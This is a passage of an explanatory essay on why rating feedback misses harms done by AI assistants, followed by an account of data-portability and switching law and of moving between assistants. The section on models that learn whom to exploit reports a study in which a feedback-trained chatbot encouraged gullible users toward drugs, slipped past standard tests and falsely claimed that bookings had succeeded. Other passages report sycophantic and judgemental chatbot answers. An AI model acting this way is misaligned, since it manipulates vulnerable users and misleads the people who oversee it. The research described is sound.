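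A user may enjoy flattery from the first day and enjoy it just as much when free to switch to another assistant. Making it easier to leave wouldn't lower that user's rating. The developer would have to look for the harm directly, for instance by checking whether the assistant had endorsed something false.

Suppose an office assistant scrambles the layout of every document, and an employee spends 20 minutes a day repairing it. The employee gives the assistant two stars in the first month and four in the sixth, though the fault remains. They may have found a quicker way to repair the documents, or they may have stopped blaming the assistant for the repairs. Having the employee spend two weeks with a rival that leaves the layout alone would help show which explanation is right. Ratings from new recruits, who haven't had time to get used to the problem, would also help.

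Being stuck with one assistant could also make flattery harder to recognise. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026), a study of 3,600 Reddit posts and their comments, found that some people had caught ChatGPT flattering them when they asked Claude or Gemini the same question. An employee whose company blocks every other assistant can't easily make that comparison at work.

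Noshin and colleagues also found that people coping with trauma, mental illness or isolation often wanted affirming answers. Some of them may know that the chatbot agrees too readily and find it comforting anyway, so their ratings aren't necessarily mistakes. But Sharma and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the Claude users who relied on it most heavily had lost or rejected their other sources of support. These users can close the app but may have nobody else to talk to, so a thumbs-up from them could reflect real comfort, adaptation to having no alternative, or both.

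## Silence, resignation and harms that go unreported

Most people never rate an AI system's answers, so developers learn from the few who do. If the people a model harms stay silent, training may never correct the harm. That depends on why they are silent and on what the developer assumes about people who don't rate answers.

### How few people respond

Users of Meta AI gave hearts to about one message in a thousand. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 programmers who used an AI assistant in Google's internal code editor. Over nine weeks, the programmers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down in 0.6% of exchanges and in about 2% of conversations.

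Visitors to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta put on a public website in 2022, gave feedback more often. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), they liked 3–4% of its messages and disliked about 3%. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) covers 227,000 conversations with the same chatbot, in which 31% of users voted at least once. Perhaps people who visit a research demonstration are keener to help than people trying to finish work.

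Paid reviewers also read about 6,200 of the BlenderBot messages that nobody had voted on, and judged 82.5% of them good and 17.5% poor. Because about 95% of all messages had no vote, this implies that for every message with a thumbs-down, there were seven or eight without a vote that reviewers would have judged poor. The ratio is rough because reviewers and users often disagree. In the 2022 data, reviewers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes and 70% of their likes.

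The people who vote, and the conversations they vote on, aren't typical. Han and colleagues found that hearts were concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. The mix can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues found that, among the conversations Claude's users rated, those with a risk of disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell why. Claude may have been giving worse answers, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. Claude may also have been making fewer simple mistakes, so that complaints about them made up less of the feedback.

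### An example with missing votes

In an invented example, 1,000 of an assistant's 10,000 interactions harm the user. If 5% of the harmed users vote down and 1% of the others vote up, the developer receives 50 negative votes and 90 positive ones. About 36% of the votes are negative, which is high enough to cause concern.

Now suppose the harmed users become resigned, and only 0.2% of them vote. The developer receives two negative votes and 90 positive ones, so about 2% of the votes are negative. The assistant is still harming 1,000 people, but the feedback looks almost the same as it would if the developer had fixed the problem, when there would be 100 positive votes and no negative ones.

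In general, if a share $h$ of interactions are harmful, a share $d$ of harmed users vote down and a share $u$ of the others vote up, then

$$\text{share of votes that are negative}=\frac{hd}{hd+(1-h)u}$$

The developer sees only the 2%, which would also appear if just 44 of the 10,000 interactions were harmful and 5% of the users harmed complained. With a thousand times as many interactions, the margin of error would shrink from about three percentage points to a tenth of a point, but the developer would still not know whether the assistant harms one user in ten or one in 200.

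Statisticians describe harmed users' missing votes as missing not at random, because whether a vote is missing depends on what it would have been. If people vote less on phones than on laptops, but are as likely to vote when displeased as when pleased, the developer can correct for the gap by giving more weight to votes from phones. Weighting can't correct for harmed users' silence unless the developer knows how often they complain, which it can't learn from the votes. BlenderBot's developers avoided this problem by having someone else read the unrated messages.

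### What training does with silence

A developer who trains on these votes must decide how to treat the thousands of interactions without a vote. The table shows three common choices applied to the same example, with approval labeled 1 and disapproval 0.

| Treatment of silence | Average label for harmful answers, if 5% of harmed users complain | The same, if 0.2% complain | Average label for harmless answers |
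|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 0 (from 50 votes) | 0 (from 2 votes) | 1 (from 90 votes) |
| Count it as acceptance | 0.95 | 0.998 | 1 |
| Count it as displeasure | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

If the developer leaves silence out of the training data, resignation reduces the number of complaints but doesn't change their content. Two complaints are too few to learn from, but a company with a thousand times as many users would have 2,000, which may be enough for a reward model to recognise the kind of answer people object to. More data can therefore help with training, although the developer still can't use it to estimate how common the harm is.

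This stops working well if some harmed users approve. Suppose ten of the 1,000 don't notice the harm and vote up. If 50 others vote down, 17% of the votes on harmful answers are positive. If only two do, 83% are positive, and training will mostly encourage those answers.

Counting silence as acceptance is the riskiest choice when users are resigned, because the already small difference between harmful and harmless answers falls from 0.05 to 0.002. Developers make a similar assumption whenever they treat a user continuing the conversation as a good sign. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tested several such signals, including whether the user replied at all, which counted even an angry reply as a success. The chatbot trained on that signal wrote the most controversial messages, possibly because these provoked people into answering.

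Meta's reward model for heart reactions treats silence as displeasure. Harmed users therefore get the same label whether they complain or have resigned themselves to the harm. But the model learns only from users who are pleased enough to react. If people who have to use an assistant stop giving hearts as well as complaining, the model will have very little to learn from.

Apathy therefore does the most damage when a developer treats people who say nothing as satisfied. Some kinds of training can still detect harm when users are apathetic.

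### Why people stop reporting

Some people stay silent because they expect complaining to achieve nothing. *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (Draper and Turow, 2019) describes people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. It treats this resignation as a rational response and argues that companies' routine practices encourage it. The paper is about privacy, but a user who has clicked thumbs-down 50 times without seeing any improvement could also reasonably conclude that giving feedback is useless.

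Resigned users still know what they would like to change. In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), John Gaventa described a deeper silence, which he called quiescence. He studied a poor Appalachian valley where a British-owned company held most of the land, and asked why people with so many reasons to protest seldom did. He argued that they had learned from repeated defeat not to try, and that powerless people may eventually stop seeing their situation as changeable. A confidential survey would probably draw a complaint from a resigned user, but it might not from someone who no longer sees a problem.

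Complaining can also be risky at work. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a 2003 study of silence, and 85% recalled an important concern they had felt unable to raise with a boss. They often feared being seen as troublemakers or damaging a relationship, and some thought speaking up would be pointless. Pinder and Harlos proposed in 2001 that silence from fear and silence from resignation need different remedies. Anonymous feedback may be enough for an employee who is afraid of their manager, but one who has given up also needs to see that complaints lead to changes.

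Effort also deters people from giving feedback, even when it amounts to one click. Nam and colleagues attribute the low voting rate at Google mainly to programmers having no reason to interrupt their work. Working around a fault may also be easier than reporting it. Noshin and colleagues found that ChatGPT users who noticed flattery often reworded their prompts or told the chatbot to play a more critical character. This solves the problem for that user, but the developer doesn't receive a complaint that might have helped everyone else.

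People can't report harm they haven't noticed, and a thumbs-down is badly suited to harm that builds up slowly. Some of the heaviest users in Sharma and colleagues' study asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. Each answer may have been sensible. Any harm would have come from asking hundreds of such questions, and no single answer deserved a thumbs-down for that.

### YouTube's feedback buttons

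The best evidence on whether complaining to an algorithm is futile comes from YouTube, which lets viewers reject recommended videos. Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, tested these controls for Mozilla with 22,722 volunteers. In the accompanying survey, *‘Nothing changed’*, 39% of people who had used the controls felt their recommendations hadn't changed at all, while 28% felt they had. Respondents were volunteers who had installed a tool for reporting bad recommendations, so they were probably less happy with YouTube than most viewers.

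The experiment is more informative than the survey. Mozilla's browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. For some volunteers, clicking it secretly pressed one of YouTube's own buttons, and for a control group it did nothing. Researchers compared how often YouTube then recommended similar videos. According to Gizmodo, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. A YouTube spokesperson replied that the controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics, because doing so could create echo chambers.

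A later test had better results for YouTube. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) created simulated viewers that watched 40 videos on a topic and then tried to remove it from their recommendations. Repeatedly clicking "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage but had little effect on the suggestions beside a video. Real viewers are less consistent, and may reject a video one day and watch a similar one the next. In a survey of 300 American adults, 44% didn't know the button existed. Some people therefore stay silent because they don't know how to complain, and others may be too pessimistic about what complaining would do.

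Mozilla also measured how effort affects the amount of feedback people give. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that volunteers with the one-click button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, while those with only YouTube's own controls gave 37. Feedback rates varied so much between people that this difference could have been due to chance. After the researchers excluded anyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was statistically significant.

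In July 2026, YouTube removed the dislike button from Shorts, its short-video format, and turned the thumbs-up into a heart. PPC Land's *YouTube kills Shorts dislike button adds 2x speed and mute today* (2026) reports the company's explanation that viewers confused "Dislike" with its other negative buttons, which made clicks ambiguous for its recommendation system. That is a fair reason to remove a button, and viewers can still choose "Not interested" or reject a channel. YouTube is also putting finer controls in a menu. But if disapproval now takes more taps than approval, Mozilla's results suggest that the share of negative feedback will fall even if viewers don't like the videos any better.

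### Models that learn whom to exploit

Harms can also go unreported when training on feedback teaches a model to give harmful answers only to people who will approve of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other models playing the users.

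In one scenario, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but 2% were gullible and rewarded encouragement. Treating everyone the same way would have lost the approval of one group. The model learned to tell the groups apart from clues in the background information that the researchers supplied about each user. It encouraged the gullible users to give in to the temptation and gave everyone else sound advice.

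This model scored about the same on standard tests for flattery and toxicity as it had before training, because the test questions didn't contain the clues that set off the harmful behaviour. A developer who looked at average ratings would also have been reassured.

In another scenario, a chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and started talking people out of their trips instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Mixing in ordinary safety data didn't help much with the therapy chatbot, even when that data made up three-quarters of the total.

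All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce but doesn't measure how often this happens. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, which used human evaluators. It found that training on human approval could make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers to factual and programming questions were right.

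More recently, Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as a personal crisis, in about one in 300 real conversations with Claude, and the risk of disempowerment generally rose with the user's vulnerability. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that Claude had learned to treat people in a crisis differently, because they also ask for different things.

The same mechanism could work against resigned users. If a model can recognise people who never click thumbs-down, perhaps by their company accounts and short, routine requests, it won't be penalised in training for answering them carelessly. The same answer to a demanding customer might be penalised. Williams and colleagues' simulated users all gave feedback, so their experiment doesn't test this. A developer could check for it by comparing the quality of answers to people who complain often and people who never do.

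### Reading dissatisfaction from what people type

Someone who never presses a feedback button can still give feedback unintentionally, by writing "no, I meant the other file", for example. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found such remarks in 454 of 1,000 longer conversations from one public collection and 485 of 1,000 from another, called WildChat. If users who don't press the buttons make such remarks this often, developers may be able to recover much of the missing feedback from the conversations.

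How much feedback users give depends heavily on what counts as feedback. *WildFeedback* (2024) examined nearly 149,000 longer conversations from WildChat and found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in only 12.8% of them. These remarks can be hard to interpret, since people may be annoyed by a justified refusal or by an answer to their own unclear question. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) concludes that such remarks help developers understand users but are noisy as a training signal.

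Nam and colleagues tried the idea at work, using a language model to classify the mood of the Google programmers' messages. The model found a positive or negative mood in about 8% of them, 13 times as many as had a thumbs vote. Most of these were negative. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 85% of the negative labels but only 75% of the neutral ones. Since the model had labelled most messages neutral, it may have missed more positive and negative messages than it found.

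Programmers whose messages were more negative were slightly less likely to use the assistant again (a correlation of 0.15). So at least some of them were free to stop, and the study can't show how well the method works on people who have to keep using the assistant.

The method should work fairly well on captive users who still need a good answer. An accountant who must use an assistant to prepare a report will correct a wrong total even if they think the developer isn't listening. They stop correcting it when they become resigned to the assistant's mistakes. Once they expect wrong totals, they may take the first draft and fix the figures in a spreadsheet, ending the conversation after one message. About a third of the Google programmers' conversations had only one message from the user, so they contained no reaction for the method to use. Many of those users were probably satisfied, but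 there is no way to tell from the records which ones had given up.

Dissatisfaction inferred from users' messages can replace many of the missing thumbs-down ratings on answers that get in the way of someone's work, but it won't reveal much about users who have stopped trying or who believe something false. Employees filling a quota have no reason to correct an answer they don't need. Others may keep their messages polite if they think their employer reads them. The method also can't detect harm that users haven't noticed, because they won't be annoyed by it.

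### People with no button

Some of the people an assistant harms never use it. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude most often risked distorting users' moral judgements by judging other people in their lives. It called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", and in some conversations told users to leave them. Users who asked for these verdicts rarely questioned them. A partner might have given a very different account, but was not in the conversation and could not rate it.

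Noshin and colleagues found the same worry among ChatGPT users on Reddit. One described people drifting away from friends who were trying to help them, because the chatbot kept telling them the friends were the problem. These users may feel supported and click thumbs-up, and their friends may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

Encouraging more people to vote wouldn't solve this. Suppose the 1,000 harmful interactions in the earlier example hurt someone other than the user, and the users in those interactions are as pleased as everyone else. About ten of these users vote up and none vote down, so training rewards the harmful answers as much as the harmless ones. If every user voted, all 1,000 votes on the harmful answers would be positive.

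The harm can become visible if it also affects the user. In some of the cases where users regretted sending a message that Claude wrote, the recipient had argued with them or blocked them. A developer could learn from those conversations, but only because the recipient had a way to retaliate. If the recipient had been hurt and said nothing, the user might have thanked Claude for its help.

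## Data portability and switching rules

Some users who never complain can still leave, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have tried to make leaving easier. Some laws give people data portability, the ability to take their data from one service and use it in another. Others require interoperability, which lets separate services work together, so that a person can leave one and still reach people on it. Still others limit how much a company can charge departing customers and how long it can delay them.

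These were the main rules in December 2026:

| Rule | Who can use it | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 20 | Individuals protected by EU data law | A machine-readable copy of data they provided | In force since May 2018 |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Users of certain services run by very large platforms | Continuous access to data, no obstacles to switching, and links between messaging apps | In force for the first platforms since March 2024 |
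| EU Data Act, Chapter VI | Customers of cloud services | Short notice periods, help with moving, and no switching charges | In force since September 2025, but charges end on 12 January 2027 |
| Utah Digital Choice Act | Users of social media in Utah | Portable data and ongoing sharing with other services | In force since July 2026, with an amended text from July 2027 |

### What a person can ask for

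Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable format and pass it to another company. It applies when the company processes the data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. People can also ask the first company to send the data directly to the second where technically feasible, but the second company doesn't have to accept it.

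European regulators count data as "provided", and therefore portable, if a person typed it in or the company observed it, as with a search history, but not if the company inferred it. Someone who asks an assistant about insulin every week can transfer the questions, but not the assistant's conclusion that they have diabetes. According to The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026), the answers an AI tool generates often fall outside the portability right too. The separate right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR does cover inferences, but the copy a person receives may not be in a format that a rival service can load.

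Most large companies now let users download their data. Direct transfers between companies are still rare, according to *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) by the Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit that develops transfer tools with large technology companies. The Initiative doubts that technical difficulty can still be the reason.

### Rules for the largest platforms

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers", companies so large that other businesses depend on them to reach customers. The European Commission designates the companies and the specific services that the rules cover. For those services, Article 6(9) goes further than the GDPR by giving users free, continuous, real-time access to data they provided or generated through their activity, and by letting them authorise another company to collect it. Gatekeepers also may not restrict users from switching between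 apps and services that they reach through the platform (Article 6(6)) or make it disproportionately difficult to end a contract (Article 6(13)).

This helps someone leave an AI assistant only if the Commission has designated the assistant under the Act. The Act's list of ten kinds of service includes virtual assistants but doesn't name chatbots. It defines a virtual assistant as software that handles requests and uses them to give access to other services or to control devices. An assistant that books restaurant tables could fit that definition better than one that only answers questions. The Commission named the first six gatekeepers in 2023 (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) but designated none of their assistants. During the Commission's recent review of the Act, the Open Markets Institute and others called on it to designate virtual assistants and chatbots, according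 to the Data Transfer Initiative. Without a designation, a ChatGPT user in the EU has to rely on the GDPR.

Article 7 requires a gatekeeper's messaging service to let its users exchange messages, pictures and files with a rival's users if the rival asks. The obligation covers conversations between two people first, group chats within two years of designation, and calls within four. The Commission designated WhatsApp and Messenger in September 2023, so calls are due by September 2027.

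### Cloud services and the end of switching charges

The Data Act targets cloud computing, where a business runs its software and stores its data on another company's machines. According to PYMNTS, it covers both rented computing power and finished software supplied online. A customer need give no more than two months' notice to switch providers, and the old provider must normally complete the move within 30 days. An office AI assistant supplied online probably counts as such a service, but the rights belong to whoever signed the contract, which at work is the employer.

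Until 12 January 2027, providers can still charge departing customers what the move costs the provider. From that date they can't charge for the move, including for transferring the data out. Customers may still have to pay ordinary service fees and their own migration costs, as Nordqvist (2026) points out in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*. They may also pay for data transfers while using two providers at once, under an exception in Article 34 that Stevens (2026) discusses in *What the Data Act Actually Changes on 12 January 2027*.

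These remaining costs could easily exceed the abolished charge. Suppose a company has built its customer service around one model. To leave, it might have to pay a €5,000 charge for moving its records and €200,000 to rebuild and test the system. Abolishing the charge would reduce its cost of leaving by about 2%.

The Commission proposed changes to the Data Act in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. Custom-made services under contracts signed before 12 September 2025 would be exempt from most of the switching rules, unless they consist of basic computing infrastructure. But Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* notes that the article phasing out switching charges would still apply to them. The package also contains exemptions for small businesses, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

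None of this had become law by late October 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations with the Parliament and the Commission would follow. The January ban on charges comes from the existing Act, so it doesn't depend on the package.

Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* explains that lawyers still can't tell whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only demand its data. PYMNTS reports that providers may charge proportionate penalties for early termination. A business with two years left on its contract could therefore move its data for free and still owe a large penalty for leaving early.

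### Utah and other measures

The *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025) requires social media companies to supply users' data in a portable format, including their "social graph", which records their connections, posts and comments. Companies must also run an interface that lets users share data with other services and notify outsiders of new posts. The act excludes private messages and any inferences the company has drawn about a user. The state can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation.

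The Act wouldn't cover a typical chatbot. Its definition of social media covers only services where users post most of the content and create profiles that others can see. A chatbot writes its answers itself and shows them to one person.

The Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026) revises the Act, though one proposed version would have repealed it before it took effect. From July 2027, companies will have five business days to supply a copy of a user's data, and users will be able to choose which parts to share. Users will also have to agree before their data can be shared as part of somebody else's social graph. Under a new provision, no company has to receive data through the interface. A small network could therefore display what its members' friends post on a large one, if those friends agree, but the large network wouldn't have to display posts from the small one.

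People in the United Kingdom kept the right to data portability in Article 20 of the GDPR after Brexit. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also allows ministers to set up "smart data" schemes, in which companies in an industry must share a customer's data when the customer asks. These schemes extend the idea of open banking, which lets people authorise one company to read their account at another.

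The United States has no general federal right to data portability, although some states, including California, give residents the right to a portable copy of their data. The Federal Trade Commission tried a simpler measure, a "click to cancel" rule that would have made ending a subscription as easy as starting it. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because of how the agency had adopted it. Such a rule would suit people who keep paying for a subscription because cancelling is a nuisance, since they often have no data they want to take with them.

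### Moving from one assistant to another

Suppose a teacher in Chicago has used ChatGPT for two years and wants to move to Google's Gemini. The teacher requests a copy of the old conversations from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the file can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link expires after 24 hours. The teacher then uploads the file to Gemini, which accepts up to 5 GB and may need a day to process it. The old chats then appear in Gemini's menu, where the teacher can search and continue them.

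The teacher next transfers the saved memories, which are the facts and preferences that an assistant stores about its user. Gemini supplies a prompt to paste into ChatGPT, which replies with a summary of the memories it has stored. The teacher then copies that summary into Gemini.

Claude uses the same method for memories. The prompt in Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* includes instructions for the old assistant to leave nothing out and to confirm that the list is complete. The method works without the cooperation of the old assistant's developer, but the user has to trust the old assistant's account of its own records. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. Someone who mostly talked to their old assistant about their family could lose much of what made it feel familiar.

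| What the teacher has built up | Does it move? |
|---|---|
| Text of past conversations | Yes, if the new assistant accepts the file |
| Saved memories and written instructions | Mostly, by copying and pasting |
| Images and files the old assistant made | Not with the chat import |
| Files stored in projects | No, the teacher has to upload them again |
| Inferences that aren't listed as memories | No |
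| Connections to email, calendars and other software | No, the teacher has to set them up again |
| The way the old model responded | No, because the new model may treat the same instructions differently |

Google's *Transfer your history to Gemini* describes the limits on images and files. Even a move between two accounts at the same company can be incomplete. A person with two ChatGPT accounts can upload one account's history to the other as a reference file, but this doesn't recreate the old chats (OpenAI, *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts*).

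Saved memories blur the legal distinction between data that people provide and data that a company infers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users who had obtained their records under the GDPR. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked, and about half contained psychological insights about the user. Because the assistant will repeat these inferences to anyone using the account, the copy-and-paste method can transfer some that Article 20 might not oblige OpenAI to hand over.

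These tools are also easiest to use in places with the weakest portability laws. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* lists the feature as unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, although people there have a legal right to portability. That right requires the company a user is leaving to release the data, but Google doesn't have to accept it. Google promoted the tool in November in a post titled *ICYMI* (2026).

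Switching may take more work as assistants do more. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) argues that people will need to move the agent, meaning the assistant as one person has set it up, with its instructions and its connections to other services. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, expect large companies to compete by holding on to this accumulated context, and propose opening it to rival services. A shared format would help, and the Data Transfer Initiative has published one for conversation histories, described in its *AI & Data Portability*. The format can record the teacher's conversations with ChatGPT, but the teacher would still have to give Gemini permission to read their calendar.

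### What people did when switching became easier

Telephone numbers provide the best evidence, because a rule changed one switching cost on a known date. Before May 1993, an American business had to give up its toll-free number to change suppliers, even if the number was printed on every advertisement and delivery van. *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* (Viard, 2007) found that prices for toll-free services fell by about 14% after numbers became portable. Businesses that stayed with their old supplier benefited too, because the supplier now had to worry about losing them.

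Studies of mobile number portability found smaller or less consistent effects. In a 2011 study, Minjung Park found that after mobile numbers became portable in the United States in 2003, prices fell by about 1% for the smallest calling plans and nearly 7% for the largest. Sean Lyons compared countries in 2006 and found that portability increased switching and lowered prices where a transfer took less than five days, but not where it took longer. Data portability may therefore have less effect when AI users wait up to a week for an export file, although they can try the new assistant in the meantime.

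Bank customers have responded less to easier switching. Since 2013, a British service has moved people's current accounts within seven working days, along with their standing orders, and redirected payments sent to the old account. Yet in 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority found that only 3% of personal customers changed banks in a year, although customers could have saved an average of £92 a year by switching. Some of those who stayed were presumably happy with their bank. Others may not have known that they could save money, or may have thought £92 wasn't worth the time it took to compare banks.

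It is harder to say how often people use the GDPR right, because companies count downloads differently and people who download their data don't necessarily switch services. Google reported that people used its export tool, Takeout, about eight million times a month in 2021. Google has billions of users, so fewer than one in a hundred can have exported anything in a typical month, and many of those were probably making backups. Borem and Dusseault (2026), in *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability*, blame low use on tools that are hard to use, services that don't work together and a lack of trust between companies.

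A portability right can help users even if few of them use it. The businesses in Viard's study gained from portability without moving, because their supplier believed they might leave. But if hardly anybody uses an export button, a developer has little reason to worry about it.

### Whether retention becomes informative again

How much an observer gains from a lower switching cost depends on how high the cost was originally. Suppose a new import tool lowers the switching cost by two points in the earlier model, where the observer starts out 50% sure that the product is good.

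| Switching cost | Belief that the product is good after one stay |
|---|---|
| Falls from 3 to 1 | Rises from 53% to 64% |
| Falls from 6 to 4 | Rises from 50% to 51% |

The first row might describe someone who stays mainly because of a page of saved preferences, and the second a company that has connected an assistant to all its records. The same tool makes the first customer's decision to stay a much better guide to quality, but the second customer's decision remains almost as uninformative as before.

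A tool that transfers memories between assistants can improve the evidence about what users prefer, even when nobody switches. Someone who has used an assistant for two years will often prefer it to a rival that starts with no memories of them, even if the rival's model is better. If the rival starts with the same memories, the comparison depends more on the models. Users who return to their old assistant after such a trial give its developer better evidence that they prefer its model.

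However, portability doesn't make people think about leaving. Subscribers who forget they are paying won't look for an export button, and a bank customer who never compares accounts doesn't benefit from a seven-day transfer. Retention among such people would stay high even if switching were free and effortless.

When leaving becomes easy, more people may also leave for reasons unrelated to the product's quality. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* suggests that some readers may prefer Claude's coding and that others may have "soured on OpenAI" over its deal with the US Department of Defense. The Data Transfer Initiative also sees people choosing assistants by their developers' values. Departures over a developer's values are important feedback for OpenAI, but a reward model trained on them would wrongly count them against answers that had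 no faults.

Portability does little about network effects. A parent who downloads every message from the class chat and leaves will still miss news of the school trip. The DMA's messaging rule addresses this by letting the parent move to another app and keep writing to people on WhatsApp. But it works only if the new app has asked to connect and the other parents accept messages from other apps. In November 2025, more than a year and a half after the rule took effect, Meta announced the first two apps that would connect to WhatsApp, the little-known BirdyChat and Haiket. This limit of portability matters less for private chatbots, which have little network effect.

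An employee under a usage mandate gains nothing from portability. Even if the manager at Accenture could move every prompt and preference to a better assistant, the firm would still count log-ins to its own tools. Employees often can't take their data anyway. OpenAI doesn't offer its export setting in ChatGPT's Business or Enterprise workspaces, and in universities an administrator decides whether members have it, according to OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace*. Google's import tool doesn't work with accounts from an employer or school. Employers have good reasons for such limits, since the conversations may contain client records or trade secrets.

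The Data Act could still help employees indirectly, because a renewed contract is better evidence of an employer's satisfaction when replacing the assistant is cheap.

### Objections

A chat history can reveal more about a person than almost anything else they store online, and portability puts all of it into one file. In *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (2026), Tech and Social Cohesion warns that in a conflict zone such a file could endanger its owner at a checkpoint. The file may also contain other people's secrets, such as a sister's illness or a colleague's divorce, and those people have no say in where it goes. The company that receives the file may then use it for training. Google says on its help page that imported chats help improve its services, including by training AI models.

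One response is to let people transfer less of their data. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, built a tool called Selective Memory that searches a file exported from ChatGPT or Claude for sensitive subjects. The user chooses what to keep or black out, and the file stays on their device until they upload the result. The tool is only a demonstration so far and requires some technical skill to install. Its keyword rules may also miss a remark about a protest or a religious meeting that would be dangerous in one country and harmless in another.

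Data export also creates a security risk, because anyone who breaks into an account can use the export button. OpenAI reduces that risk by making the download link expire and requiring users to be signed in, though both measures slow the move. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025) proposes that companies check each other's security before transferring data directly. The organisation also argues that people will move their data whether or not a safe method exists. Many already give AI agents such as OpenClaw their passwords and unrestricted access to their files, which is far riskier than a transfer between two companies that have checked each other's security.

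A harder objection to answer is that portability may help large companies more than the small ones it is meant to help, because people who are free to choose may move their data to a company they have heard of. Shi, Chiang and Rhee argued in 2006 that number portability in Hong Kong had worked against the smaller mobile networks, partly because calls within a large network were cheaper. Lam and Liu give another reason in *Does Data Portability Facilitate Entry?* (2020). People who know they can take their data with them later may share more with the dominant company now, and it can use what it learns to improve its product.

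*Data Portability between Online Services* (Syrmoudis et al., 2021) examined 182 services, including the 100 most visited websites in Germany. Contrary to what critics of large companies might expect, the most popular services let people export and import more data than their smaller competitors did. This may be because so few rivals could use the data. Syrmoudis and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of any system for direct transfers.

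Lawmakers can reduce the advantage of large companies by placing the heaviest duties on them, as the DMA does. Utah's Act makes no such distinction, so a start-up with a few thousand members must build the same kind of interface as Facebook. The 2027 amendment spares the start-up from also building an import tool, but it allows Facebook to refuse posts from the start-up's members.

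## Whether freedom to leave makes products serve their users

Laws that make switching easier are based on the idea that companies treat people better when people can leave. This is true in the simplest economic models, where two firms selling identical products compete until customers get the best deal either could offer. AI products are more complicated, because many of them improve as more people use them and users can't always tell a good answer from a pleasing one.

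### When users improve the product for each other

Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2022), in *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces*, modelled two platforms that recommend things to their users and learn from the results. Each platform chooses a learning method to attract as many users as possible. Each user then chooses a platform and stays with it until the learning is over. Users know how good each platform will be and are free to choose the better one.

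With a single user, competition works perfectly. If one platform offers less than the best possible method, the other can win the user by offering it. With many users, each person's data improves the recommendations for everyone else on the same platform. Let $R_A(n)$ be what method $A$ is worth to each user when $n$ people use it. If all $N$ users are on platform 1, anyone who moves to platform 2 alone will be its only source of data, so they all stay as long as

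$$R_{A_1}(N)\ge R_{A_2}(1)$$

Suppose the best method is worth 90 to each user if everybody uses it, but only 60 to a lone user. A platform with a worse method, worth 70 to each user when everybody is there, can keep them all, because a user who leaves alone gets at most 60. They would each gain 20 by moving together to a platform with the best method. Under fairly mild assumptions, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the market can settle at any value per user from 60 to 90, but not outside that range. Retention would be 100% at either end, so it would show only that the product is at least as good for each user as leaving alone.

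A company that enters the market late has a particularly hard time. The first platform already has everyone's data, so it can keep its users with a service barely better than 60, even if the newcomer's method is much better.

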